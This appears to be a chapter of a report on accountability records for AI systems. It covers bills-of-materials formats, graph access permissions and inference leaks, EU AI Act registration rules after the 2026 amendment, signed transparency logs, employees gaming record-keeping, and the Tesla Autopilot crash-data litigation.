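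SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main standards. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in April 2024. The AI profile covers a model's identifiers, version, licence, training data, test metrics and limitations. CycloneDX also has terms for AI, and Erfan and colleagues used it for their bills of materials.

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes datasets. According to Google Research's *Croissant*, the format builds on schema.org, a vocabulary for web pages that more than 40 million datasets already used. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can record provenance in PROV-O, including the people or software responsible for each step. It can also express conditions of use in ODRL, the language for permissions and prohibitions that AIUP uses.

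| Format | Main subject | How it joins a knowledge graph | Adoption for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | Components of software and AI systems | Directly, through JSON-LD | Limited |
| CycloneDX | Components of software and AI systems | After someone maps its fields to terms | Limited |
| Croissant 1.1 | Datasets | Directly, through JSON-LD | 700,000 datasets across all versions |

A vendor could list LoanScorer's components in either of two competing formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that they are sometimes incompatible and that the choice confuses developers. It attributes the slow adoption of bills of materials to limited awareness and a shortage of mature, easy-to-use tools.

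Croissant is much more widespread, probably because Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large dataset repositories, build it into their sites. A dataset's creator may therefore get a Croissant description with little extra work. But MLCommons published the figure of 700,000 when it announced version 1.1, so most of those descriptions must predate the new provenance features. Few are likely to name the people who collected or approved the data.

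The vendor could combine the three formats by describing PastLoans in Croissant, listing LoanScorer's components in SPDX, and recording the people and approvals in RAInS. If all three used the same identifier for PastLoans, a query could go from the refused application to the model, then to the dataset and whoever approved it. The supplier could similarly provide a bill of materials for each version of TextReader, but it may not want to show the vendor everything on the list.

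## Who may see which parts of the record

A complete account of what went into TextReader would help the vendor judge its faults, but it could also show competitors where the supplier gets its data. The two companies have to negotiate, because the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, adds fines for breaking this rule.

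Many other people may want to see LoanScorer's record, and showing it to any of them could do some harm.

| Reader | What they need to know | What this may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at the vendor | Specifications, test results and past faults | The supplier's trade secrets |
| The bank, as deployer | Intended use, limitations, duties and changes of version | Methods that the bank could copy |
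| Regulators | Legal checks and approvals, and who made them | Trade secrets, if the regulator's files leak |
| Auditors | The evidence behind each claim, including failed tests | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
| Incident investigators | Exact versions, logs and everyone involved | Customers' data and employees' names |
| Rejected applicants | The model's role in the decision, the main reasons and where to complain | Ways to game the score |
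| The public | Which systems exist, what they are for and which companies are behind them | Details that help an attacker |

There is little evidence about what rejected applicants want. The experts in Naja and colleagues' workshops were lawyers and computing specialists, not people whom an AI system had turned down. The law at least sets a minimum. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

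Security details often need to stay secret only temporarily. If fraudsters can fool TextReader by altering a bank statement in a particular way, the supplier should tell the vendor immediately and the public after fixing the fault.

### Separate graphs with read permissions

The vendor has so far kept all its triples in one named graph, VendorRecord, so the simplest choice is to share all of them or none. It can instead divide the triples by sensitivity and decide who may read each part.

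| Named graph | Example of its contents | Applicant | Bank | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PublicRecord | Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CustomerRecord | Limitations | No | Yes | Yes |
| StaffRecord | Approvals and who made them | No | No | Yes |

SPARQL has no permissions of its own, so the database software has to apply them:

1. The reader logs in, and the software establishes who they are.
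2. It looks up the named graphs that this reader may see.
3. It runs the query on those graphs alone, as if the others did not exist.
4. It logs the reader, the query and the time.

Suppose the applicant, the bank and the regulator all send this query:

```
SELECT ?use ?limitation ?approver
WHERE {
  ex:LoanScorer ex:intendedUse ?use .
  OPTIONAL { ex:LoanScorer ex:limitation ?limitation . }
  OPTIONAL {
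    ?approval a ex:Approval .
    ?approval prov:used ex:LoanScorer .
    ?approval prov:wasAssociatedWith ?approver .
  }
}
```

They get different answers:

| Reader | use | limitation | approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "Rank personal-loan applications for a loan officer to review" | | |
| Bank | The same | "Less accurate for short credit histories" | |
| Regulator | The same | "Less accurate for short credit histories" | Carol |

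The applicant could easily misread the blanks, because an empty approver column might now also mean that the vendor is hiding the name. The software should therefore show each reader a list of the kinds of information it withholds from them. The list should be the same for every model, because a note that appeared only beside models with a hidden limitation would reveal that the limitation exists.

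The vendor has also put the limitation in the wrong graph. It belongs in PublicRecord because an applicant with a short credit history has the most reason to know about it, and the bank may not pass it on. The limitation is also unlikely to be a trade secret if the vendor tells every customer about it.

Identifiers can also reveal names. If PublicRecord mentions an approval called "CarolsApproval", readers can see Carol's name even though it is stored in another graph. A meaningless number would be safer.

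### Conditions on access

A yes or no is too simple when access depends on the reader's reasons. The vendor might let the regulator see employees' names only during an investigation. It can write this rule in ODRL, the language for permissions and prohibitions:

```
ex:StaffPolicy a odrl:Set ;
  odrl:permission [
    odrl:target ex:StaffRecord ;
    odrl:action odrl:read ;
    odrl:assignee ex:Regulator ;
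    odrl:constraint [
      odrl:leftOperand odrl:purpose ;
      odrl:operator odrl:eq ;
      odrl:rightOperand ex:Investigation
    ]
  ] .
```

The *assignee* is the reader, the *target* is the graph the rule covers, and the *action* is what the reader may do with it. The *constraint* requires the purpose to equal "Investigation". The vendor could add a duty, such as telling Carol afterwards that someone looked up her name.

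Like any ODRL policy, this one needs other software to enforce it. Its advantage over rules written into program code is that an auditor can query it, for example to list everyone who may read StaffRecord.

The software also can't verify the regulator's stated purpose. People with legitimate access sometimes abuse it. Ibáñez and colleagues mention that since 2016 hundreds of employees of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement have faced investigations for misusing confidential databases, including to stalk people and pass data to criminals. Permissions would not have stopped employees who were entitled to log in. A query log makes such abuse easier to find, provided someone other than the people it covers reads it.

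### Filtered views

A read permission opens or closes a whole named graph, but a reader may need a less detailed version of something inside it. The bank has a fair interest in knowing that somebody senior approved LoanScorer, without needing Carol's name. The vendor can produce a filtered view with a CONSTRUCT query, which returns new triples instead of a table:

```
CONSTRUCT { ?model ex:approvedByRole ?role . }
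WHERE {
  ?approval a ex:Approval .
  ?approval prov:used ?model .
  ?approval prov:wasAssociatedWith ?person .
  ?model a ex:Model .
  ?person ex:jobTitle ?role .
}
```

The result is one triple stating that the head of credit risk approved LoanScorer. The vendor can put this triple in CustomerRecord and keep the original closed. If the vendor stores the view, it has to rerun the query whenever the record changes, or the bank will read old information. Running the query for each reader avoids this but takes more computing.

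### Queries across graphs that stay with their owners

The supplier may refuse to hand over a copy of its record but agree to answer questions about it. SPARQL allows for this with federated queries, which send part of a question to another organisation's server. Here the ombudsman starts from the bank's record of the refusal and asks the supplier about the version of TextReader involved:

```
SELECT ?version ?limitation
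WHERE {
  ex:JuneRefusal prov:used ?version .
  SERVICE ex:SupplierServer {
    ?version ex:limitation ?limitation .
  }
}
```

The bank's server looks up JuneRefusal and finds TextReader-May. It sends the lines inside the SERVICE block to the supplier's server, usually with TextReader-May filled in. The supplier's server applies its own permissions and returns the limitation that TextReader adds up the incomes of joint account holders. The bank's server then combines the two parts into one answer. The supplier keeps its graph and can withdraw access at any time.

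The supplier can also see from the query that someone is asking about the faults of the May version, which may be the first sign of an investigation. A regulator can avoid warning the supplier by obtaining a copy of the record and querying it privately.

Federated queries also depend on every server working. If the supplier's server is down, the query normally fails. A programmer can tell the software to ignore such failures, but the limitation column will then be blank, and the ombudsman might conclude that TextReader had no known faults.

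### How a filtered answer reveals a hidden fact

Some filters fail because they act too late. Suppose the vendor's software runs every query on the full graph and then deletes employees' names from the results. The bank can still ask a question with the name already in it:

```
ASK {
  ?approval a ex:Approval .
  ?approval prov:used ex:LoanScorer .
  ?approval prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:Carol .
}
```

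The answer is "true", which contains no name to delete. Running the query only on the graphs that the bank may read prevents this leak. But the bank can still read that the head of credit risk approved the model and look up who that is on the vendor's website.

Averages can leak too. Suppose the bank lets an auditor see how long its loan officers take on average to review a recommendation, but hides individual times to protect the staff. The auditor asks for the average of all seven officers, which is 35 seconds, and then for the average of those who joined before June, which is 40 seconds. Only Erin joined later. In general, if *n* people have an average of *A*, and all but one of them have an average of *B*, the remaining person's value is

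*x* = *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*.

For Erin this is 7 × 35 − 6 × 40 = 5 seconds. A rule against averages for fewer than five people would not have helped, since the groups had seven and six members.

The bank could allow only a fixed set of reports, or have the software compare each new query with earlier ones. It could also add random errors to the averages. With an error of up to two seconds in each average, the auditor's estimate for Erin could be off by up to 7 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 26 seconds, which makes it nearly useless. The software would have to give the same altered answer every time; otherwise the auditor could repeat the query and average the errors away.

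Protecting Erin in this way may conflict with the purpose of the audit. Five seconds is probably too short for a real review, so a regulator checking whether officers review refusals properly should get the exact times.

### Employees' names

The names of Alice, Bob and Carol are personal data under the GDPR, so the vendor needs a legal basis for storing and sharing them. It also has practical reasons to limit who sees them, since a rejected applicant who found Bob's name might blame him for the bank's decision, and strangers might harass him online. The applicant mainly needs to know which organisation must answer a complaint.

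The vendor could replace each name with a code and keep the key in a separate graph for investigators. An auditor could then see that Person-17 built LoanScorer and a different person, Person-31, approved it, without knowing either name. The codes protect staff less when the record is detailed, because someone who knows that Bob left in June may recognise him as the person whose entries stop that month.

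Companies can also use employee privacy as an excuse to hide senior managers' decisions. Executives who represent a company usually appear in public registers already, so withholding their names does little to protect them. It would be reasonable to publish the names of people who can legally speak for the company and restrict access to the other names.

### The EU database

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach in its register of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the register to include the names and contact details of people who are responsible for registering a system and have legal authority to represent the company, and allows other personal data only where necessary. The register will therefore not normally name the people who designed, built or approved a system.

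The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields. Most of them will be public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a restricted section with a shorter list. These are the fields for a high-risk system:

| Information from the provider | Public section | Restricted section |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider and anyone acting for it | Yes | Yes |
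| Trade name and other identifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and basic operating logic | Yes | No |
| Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate, if there is one | Yes | No |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |

The restricted section omits more than its purpose requires. According to the text of *Article 49* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only the Commission and certain national authorities may read it, yet it leaves out how the systems work. Keeping information from the public doesn't explain why officials who supervise police systems can read less about them in the register than anyone can read about LoanScorer. These officials can request the documents separately, but they first need to know what to ask for.

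VioGén, the Spanish system for estimating the danger to victims of gender violence, would probably go in the restricted section of the EU database, at least for police use. A victim could not look up what data it used. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, will not be in the database at all, because providers register them nationally.

LoanScorer belongs in the public section. Its vendor must register it, but the bank does not have to register its use, because only deployers that are public bodies must do so. Those bodies must link their entry to the provider's and, unless the entry is in the restricted section, summarise their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Other deployers may register voluntarily, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An applicant who has never heard of LoanScorer and searches for the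 bank may therefore find nothing.

### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

A provider can decide that a system in one of the Act's high-risk areas is exempt because it poses no significant risk. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register such a system anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting this duty.

The main argument for deletion was that registering exempt systems would be disproportionate paperwork. An exempt system by definition poses no significant risk, and its provider must document the reasons for the exemption in an assessment that the authorities can request. The IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society and some legislators feared a loophole.

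European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, was one of 60 signatories of a letter opposing the deletion. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that a provider would avoid registration just by claiming that its system was not high-risk, which would bring the Act close to self-regulation. Regulators would also have more trouble finding risky systems. EDRi cites the Commission's own estimate that each company would save about €100.

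EDRi has the better argument. The right to request an assessment is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know the system exists, and registering it costs only €100. A provider could hide a dangerous system by illegally failing to register it, but the duty to register would still let regulators catch honest mistakes and would make concealment riskier. The best objection is that trivial entries might clutter the register, but readers could filter them out by the exemption each entry states.

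The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators had restored the registration duty, and the regulation of July 2026 leaves Article 49 unchanged. It removes only two of the nine fields for exempt systems, points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B, which required a short summary of the reasons for the exemption and a list of the EU countries where the system was available. In the recitals, EU lawmakers call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but want it to be simpler.

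The public will therefore see which exemption a provider claims, but not why the provider thinks it applies. An entry might state only that a recruitment tool performs "a narrow procedural task", with no detail about the task beyond the description of the tool's purpose. The lawmakers also did not update Article 49(4), which still requires point 9 in the restricted section although that point no longer exists. The same paragraph leaves out point 6, the claimed exemption, so officials won't find it in the entries for police systems.

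### When registration begins

The new dates leave it unclear when companies have to start registering.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duty to register (Article 49) | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and main duties for systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and main duties for AI in products covered by Annex I | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
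| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Due by 2 August 2030 |

The amending regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 49, which sets out the registration duty, is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as formally applicable from August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, so companies would have to register high-risk systems before those rules apply.

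They also seem to have nowhere to register. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported in July that the Commission had apparently pushed the database back to the second half of 2027. The Commission has a website for it, labelled "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept". The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it the official database and says it is open to the public. But the welcome page has no entries, download link or query interface, so it doesn't show that the register works. As of December 2026, the database appears to have no public data to download or query.

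Many existing systems may never appear in the register. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. If the vendor sells LoanScorer before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, it will probably not have to register the system. The bank could go on using LoanScorer for years, so an applicant who finds no entry cannot conclude that the bank uses no AI.

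### AICat, a catalogue format for the register

Article 71 states that the public information should be machine-readable but does not prescribe a format, so a downloadable spreadsheet would probably be enough. *AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) proposes a format that other graphs can link to. It extends DCAT, W3C's vocabulary for data catalogues. The EU already uses a version of DCAT for its public data portal, so its staff know the approach and its software supports it.

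DCAT describes a catalogue as a collection of resources, each with details such as a title and a publisher. AICat adds AI systems and models to the resources that a catalogue can contain, and takes most of its terms from AIRO and the Data Privacy Vocabulary. An entry for LoanScorer might look like this:

| Question | Relation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system called? | title | LoanScorer |
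| Who provides it? | isProvidedBy | Vendor |
| What is it for? | hasPolicy | A policy that permits assessing people for personal loans |
| Is it available? | hasMarketAvailabilityStatus | On the market |
| Where? | hasCountry | Austria, Ireland |
| What data trained it? | hasTrainingData | PastLoans |
| Which models does it use? | hasModel | TextReader-May |

The intended purpose is an AIUP policy, so a program can compare it with the purposes of other systems. The last row could be even more useful, because a regulator could use it to find every registered system that contains a faulty model. But Annex VIII does not require providers to name the models inside their systems. Golpayegani and colleagues added these fields from another annex, which covers what makers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them. The register would contain this information only if providers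 volunteered it or the law changed.

AICat by design leaves out longer descriptions, such as a system's operating logic and the findings of fundamental rights assessments. A more serious omission is that it has no field for the exemption a provider claims under Article 49(2). With that field, anyone could search for systems that assess creditworthiness and whose providers claim the exemption. Each result would deserve a closer look, because systems that profile people don't qualify for it.

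The format would need some corrections before the Commission could adopt it. The paper predates the 2026 amendment, so its format still requires a list of countries for exempt systems. The format also puts every biometric system in the restricted section, but Article 49(4) covers only those used for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. So an emotion recognition system that a shop uses on its customers seems to belong in the public section.

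### When the vendor hosts its own record

A vendor that keeps LoanScorer's record on its own server can set the read permissions, take the server offline after a complaint, see which employees a regulator is asking about, or show the regulator a different version from the one it shows the bank. To guard against the last of these, the vendor could deposit a hash of the record with an outsider at each release. An investigator could then check that a copy from the server matched the record as it stood at that release, and the outsider would not have to see any secrets.

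The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain how they work, and keep any documents the Office considers necessary. Inspectors can copy records and question staff, and companies that supply misleading information can be fined. These powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or group, and systems within very large online platforms. LoanScorer uses another firm's model, so national regulators would supervise it.

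Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents in a machine-readable format through those national regulators. They also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. If the vendor had a graph, the regulator could send an equality authority only the tests for bias against older applicants.

The Commission controls the EU database's server, but providers enter the information and keep it up to date. Article 71 does not require the Commission to preserve earlier versions. If the vendor changed LoanScorer's stated purpose after a complaint, the old wording might no longer be visible. Storing each version in its own dated named graph would prevent this.

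Moving everything to one trusted host also has risks. Ibáñez and colleagues warn that processes controlled entirely by a central body are prone to abuse of power, and they want research on graphs that many parties hold and manage. A single store of every company's trade secrets and employees' names would also attract thieves. The vendor could instead keep the full record and, at each release, deposit a sealed copy of the approvals, test results and intended purpose with an independent body. The ombudsman could then open the copy without the vendor's permission, although the vendor would have chosen what to write in it.

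## False entries, resistance and records without consequences

A vendor's record can contain false entries even if an independent body keeps a copy of it safe. If the vendor adds a triple stating that Carol approved LoanScorer on 3 March, the triple looks the same whether or not she approved it, and it satisfies any rule that requires an approval.

An entry can also be backdated or out of date. Carol may have approved the model in June, after the first complaint, and entered the date as 3 March. Or she may have approved it in March, but Bob has since retrained it. W3C describes RDF graphs as static snapshots, so a triple that was true in March stays in the graph until someone removes it. Giving each version of the model its own identifier deals with the retraining, but an investigator needs evidence from outside the entry to discover the false date.

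### What signatures and timestamps establish

Cryptography can provide some of this evidence. When Carol signs her approval, her software combines a hash of the text with a secret key that only she should have. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has since changed even one character, but it doesn't show whether Carol read Bob's test results before signing.

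| Technique | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The content is the same as when someone calculated the hash | Whether it was true then |
| Digital signature | Someone with Carol's key signed this exact content | Whether it is true, and whether Carol was the one using the key |
| Timestamp from an outsider | The content existed by that time | When the event it describes took place |
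| Log that nobody can edit | Nobody has removed or reordered the entries | What people never entered |
| Statement-level provenance in RDF 1.2 | Whom the graph names as the source of a claim | Whether that person really made the claim |

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) defines a standard format for signed claims, such as a university's claim that someone holds a degree. W3C warns in it that "verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The recipient still has to decide whether to trust the signer on that subject. An auditor's signature on a bias test deserves more trust than the vendor's, even though the same mathematics is used to check both.

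In RDF 1.2, Bob's claim about the bias test would look like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| BobsClaim | reifies | The triple "LoanScorer passed BiasTest" |
| BobsClaim | wasAttributedTo | Bob |
| BobsClaim | generatedAtTime | 2 March |

W3C calls BobsClaim a reifier. The graph can also contain an auditor's claim that the model failed the test without contradicting itself, because it asserts only that Bob and the auditor made their claims. If the vendor wants to vouch for Bob's result, it can assert the inner triple as well. But the attribution is also just a triple, and anyone who can edit the graph could have added it. Bob should therefore sign the claim, so that nobody can forge one in his name.

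Signatures don't stop the vendor from quietly replacing one signed statement with another. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out an internet standard that addresses this for software. It works in four steps:

1. The issuer, for example the vendor, signs a statement about a product.
2. A separate service checks the signature and any other conditions it has published.
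3. The service adds the statement to a log that allows additions but no deletions or changes.
4. It returns a receipt, which proves that the statement is in the log.

Anyone with access to the log can check that it is consistent and that everyone sees the same sequence. The issuer corrects a statement by adding a new one, and the old one remains visible. If the content is secret, the issuer can register its hash instead.

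With such a log, the vendor could not pass off an approval written in June as one from March, because the log would show that it arrived in June. A late entry may still be honest, since people sometimes forget to file things. The log would give the ombudsman a reason to ask about the delay, but it would not show why the entry was late.

Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". The claim about accountability is too strong if accountability requires a forum that can question and judge. The log makes the author of a false statement identifiable and the statement hard to deny later. Even that depends on how people manage their keys. If the whole credit risk team shares one key, a signature identifies the team but not Carol, and a signature made with a stolen key identifies the wrong person.

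To find out whether a signed entry is true, somebody has to compare it with evidence its author didn't control. The ombudsman could check Carol's approval against her emails from March, or have an outsider repeat Bob's bias test. These checks are slow, so they make sense only for the few entries a complaint depends on.

### How record-keeping changes the work

People also change how they work when they know that someone is recording it. Chappidi and colleagues call the effects of this "accountability capture". They build on a theory that Philip Agre published in 1993, when companies were starting to track work by computer. Agre argued that computers do not simply observe work as they find it. Somebody first has to reorganise the work into units that a computer can track. The process has five phases, which could look like this at the vendor:

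| Phase | What it involves | Approving a model at the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Studying an activity and choosing its basic units | The compliance team decides that an approval consists of reading the tests, deciding and signing |
| Articulation | Defining how the units fit together | It requires that order and a single approver |
| Imposition | Getting people to work that way | The vendor forbids the release of any model without a signed form |
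| Instrumentation | Setting up the means of recording | Software logs Carol's name and the time |
| Elaboration | Storing, analysing and reusing the records | Managers count how many models each person approves a month |

The graph may then describe the official procedure more accurately than it describes the actual work. Perhaps Carol decided over two weeks of conversations with Bob and signed the form as an afterthought. The record shows one person deciding at one moment, and an investigator would not know to ask about the conversations. Once managers start counting approvals, Carol also has a reason to approve models faster, so a record meant to show care could reduce it.

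Chappidi and colleagues illustrate the theory with software that monitors office attendance. Some employees who have to come in a certain number of days swipe their badge, have a coffee and go home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which requires recording when people leave as well as when they arrive. Records about such software can help employees challenge an unfair rule, but can also help them find the easiest way to satisfy it.

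### A survey of 100 practitioners

To see whether this happens in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and invited those who worked with such systems to the full survey until they had 100. These are some of the results:

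| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It also keeps records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Employees have pushed back against record-keeping or evaded it | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
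| The organisation has found problems in its records | 16% |
| It has to record information that it would prefer not to | 16% |

Problems in the records included missing details, irrelevant information and inconsistencies between systems that nobody could reconcile. The reported share covers only the faults that organisations noticed, so the true share is probably higher.

Some of the resistance was passive. Respondents described colleagues who became less active at work or "depressed and less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Others said employees avoided the record-keeping because they found the technology difficult, which is a software design problem, not evidence of bad faith.

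One respondent described a more serious case, in which people made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audits. An auditor who looked only on the day of the audit would have found a complete and consistent record. The log described by Birkholz and colleagues could expose this, because both sets of changes would stay visible with their times. But the organisation would have to log that information, and the auditor would have to check entries from before and after the visit.

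The survey is good evidence that resistance happens but weak evidence of how often. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 23% could reflect a true figure from about 16% to 32%, and people who answer paid surveys online are not a random sample. Most respondents had at most five years' experience, so they may know little about how senior managers treat the records. They also described their own workplaces from memory. They may not have noticed colleagues who evaded record-keeping successfully, and those who disliked the system may have been quick to see evasion. The respondents' systems included tools for purchasing and logistics as well as hiring, and none of the questions was about knowledge graphs.

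In the same survey, 58 respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Some mentioned better compliance, employee wellbeing or efficiency. One wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant", and another wrote that employees took more care over customers' details. The survey's limits apply here too. A respondent who had set up the record-keeping would have reason to think well of it, and a change that is good for the company may not help a rejected applicant. Still, half of the whole sample reported a positive change, which is evidence against the idea that recording people's work mostly causes resentment.

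### Whether naming people makes them careful or defensive

Naming people, as Naja and colleagues propose, encourages them to be careful. If Carol knows her name will appear beside the approval, she has more reason to read the test results first. Birkholz and colleagues expect signed logs to have this effect on reputable companies, and the survey respondents who noticed their colleagues taking more care give the idea a little support.

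Recording names can also protect people. If Bob warned that LoanScorer was unreliable for older applicants and Carol released it anyway, a signed and dated warning is his best defence. Without it, he might be blamed because everyone knows he built the model. Anonymous records would not prevent scapegoating, since managers can pick a culprit without any records.

The first argument against recording names is that the people named may write entries to protect themselves. Carol could approve every model "subject to satisfactory performance in use", which would let her blame the bank for any failure. Bob could list 60 possible limitations so that whatever goes wrong is on the list, but the one he is worried about would then be hard to find. They could also settle the difficult questions by phone and write down only the result. Each of these records would pass a completeness check but be less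 useful than an honest paragraph.

A detailed graph could also shift blame from executives to the staff below them. Bob might appear in hundreds of triples, because he runs the training and fills in the forms, while the executive who set the release date appears in none. An investigator who searches for the people connected with LoanScorer would find Bob first and most often, and the attribution rule would encourage the investigator to stop there.

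Nobody seems to have compared named and unnamed records of AI development, so the choice rests on these arguments. On balance, the vendor should name people, because individuals cannot be judged fairly otherwise. But it should record names for decisions about budgets and deadlines as well as technical work, let people file objections that their managers cannot delete, and keep the record out of performance reviews. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers. In their survey, 47% reported this use, so the risk is real. The hardest part would be convincing employees that the restriction will survive a change of management.

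### A crash record that Tesla said it could not find

A record has consequences only if a forum obtains it, understands it and has the power to act on it. No published investigation seems to have depended on an accountability graph, so the evidence has to come from other records of AI systems. In one Florida court case, meeting all three conditions took more than six years.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He looked away from the road to pick up a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

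As Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car immediately sent Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months later, an employee told him the data were corrupted. Tesla said for years that it did not have the record. In 2024 the lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides Leon family got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker, who found the record within minutes on a copy of the memory. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

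The record showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and had planned a path through the place where the couple were standing. Tesla argued that the record also showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly liable, and the company's share of the damages was about $243 million. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering the data.

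It is hard to tell how much the record affected the verdict. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the reporters that the dispute over the data probably had a significant impact, but Tesla called it irrelevant when asking for a new trial. The jurors could at least see what the car had detected, which they could not have done if the plaintiffs had accepted the company's answer.

The system produced this record, so it did not identify the people who had designed Autopilot. An Autopilot engineer testified that "someone" at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the copy on the company's central database. A provenance log of deletions, kept where Tesla could not edit it, might have shown who deleted the copy and when.

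The case also bears on the worry about scapegoats. Tesla said that McGee was fully to blame, because the law and the owner's manual make the driver responsible whether or not Autopilot is on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, so neither the driver's carelessness nor the product's defect excused the other party.

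Sometimes the individual is the cause. A Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An accurate record can clear a company as well as incriminate it, so companies have some reason to keep one.

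The Florida verdict may not be final. The judge refused to set it aside in February 2026, but in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or reduce the damages, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla has since settled other cases, including one about a driver who died in California in 2023 when his car hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on. The terms are confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The threat of a jury seeing the evidence may have helped the family get a settlement, but the public will not get a judgement on what happened.

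### Crash reports and what a regulator can do with them

A regulator can act on required records without waiting for a lawsuit. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. These reports prompted it to open an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation concerned whether the software detected when poor visibility impaired it and warned the driver. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and closed in March 2026. Opening an investigation does not establish that a product is defective.

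NHTSA also examined the reports themselves. Companies generally had to file them within one or five days of learning of a crash, but Tesla had filed several of them months late (Claims Journal, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. In October 2025 NHTSA formally asked the company for information about the delays. The regulator could spot them by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report. An accountability graph should likewise store the time of an event separately from the time it was recorded, so that long gaps between the two are easy to query.

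The reports are less useful for judging how safe the software is. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that manufacturers do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore cannot calculate a crash rate or tell whether forty crashes occurred over one million miles or one billion.

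The senators also accused Tesla of choosing misleading definitions for the safety statistics it publishes. Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the software was on within the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver saw the car heading for a wall and took control ten seconds before impact, the crash would be missing from Tesla's statistics. Such a record could mislead readers even if every number in it were correct. A graph can reduce this risk by linking each figure to its definition, but only for readers who follow the link.

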